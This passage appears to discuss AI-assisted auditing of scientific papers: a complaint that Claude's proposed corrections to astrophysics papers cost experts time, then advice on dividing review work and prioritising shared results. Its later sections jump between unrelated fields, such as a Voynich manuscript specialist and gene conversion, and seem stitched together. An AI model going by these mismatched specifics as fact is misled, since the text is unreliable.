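An unreliable AI reviewer can create more work than it saves. Durrett complains that the audit of astrophysics papers, which was meant to use AI to fix human errors, ended up using people's time to correct the AI. One of Claude's proposed corrections was "not a sentence, nor really a claim", so an expert had to work out what it meant before judging it. If an expert needed an hour for each of the 872 reported errors, checking them all would take about 22 working weeks.

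### Where to begin

Reviewers can save time by dividing a manuscript into parts that need different kinds of knowledge. Anyone with some programming experience can compare two numbers or confirm an identity by differentiation. A data specialist can check whether the program read the right files and left out the right records. Only the choice of model and the interpretation need someone from the field, such as a specialist on the Voynich manuscript. Field specialists' time is the hardest to get, so they shouldn't have to spend it looking for bugs.

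It also makes sense to start with the results that other people are most likely to use. An early check of the gene conversion result, for example, could save geneticists from revising other analyses needlessly. Checking the trial designs is urgent because a wrong error rate could influence how researchers plan a study with patients. Testing shared programs such as Annihilator and ERAS separately would be more efficient than finding the same bug in one manuscript after another.
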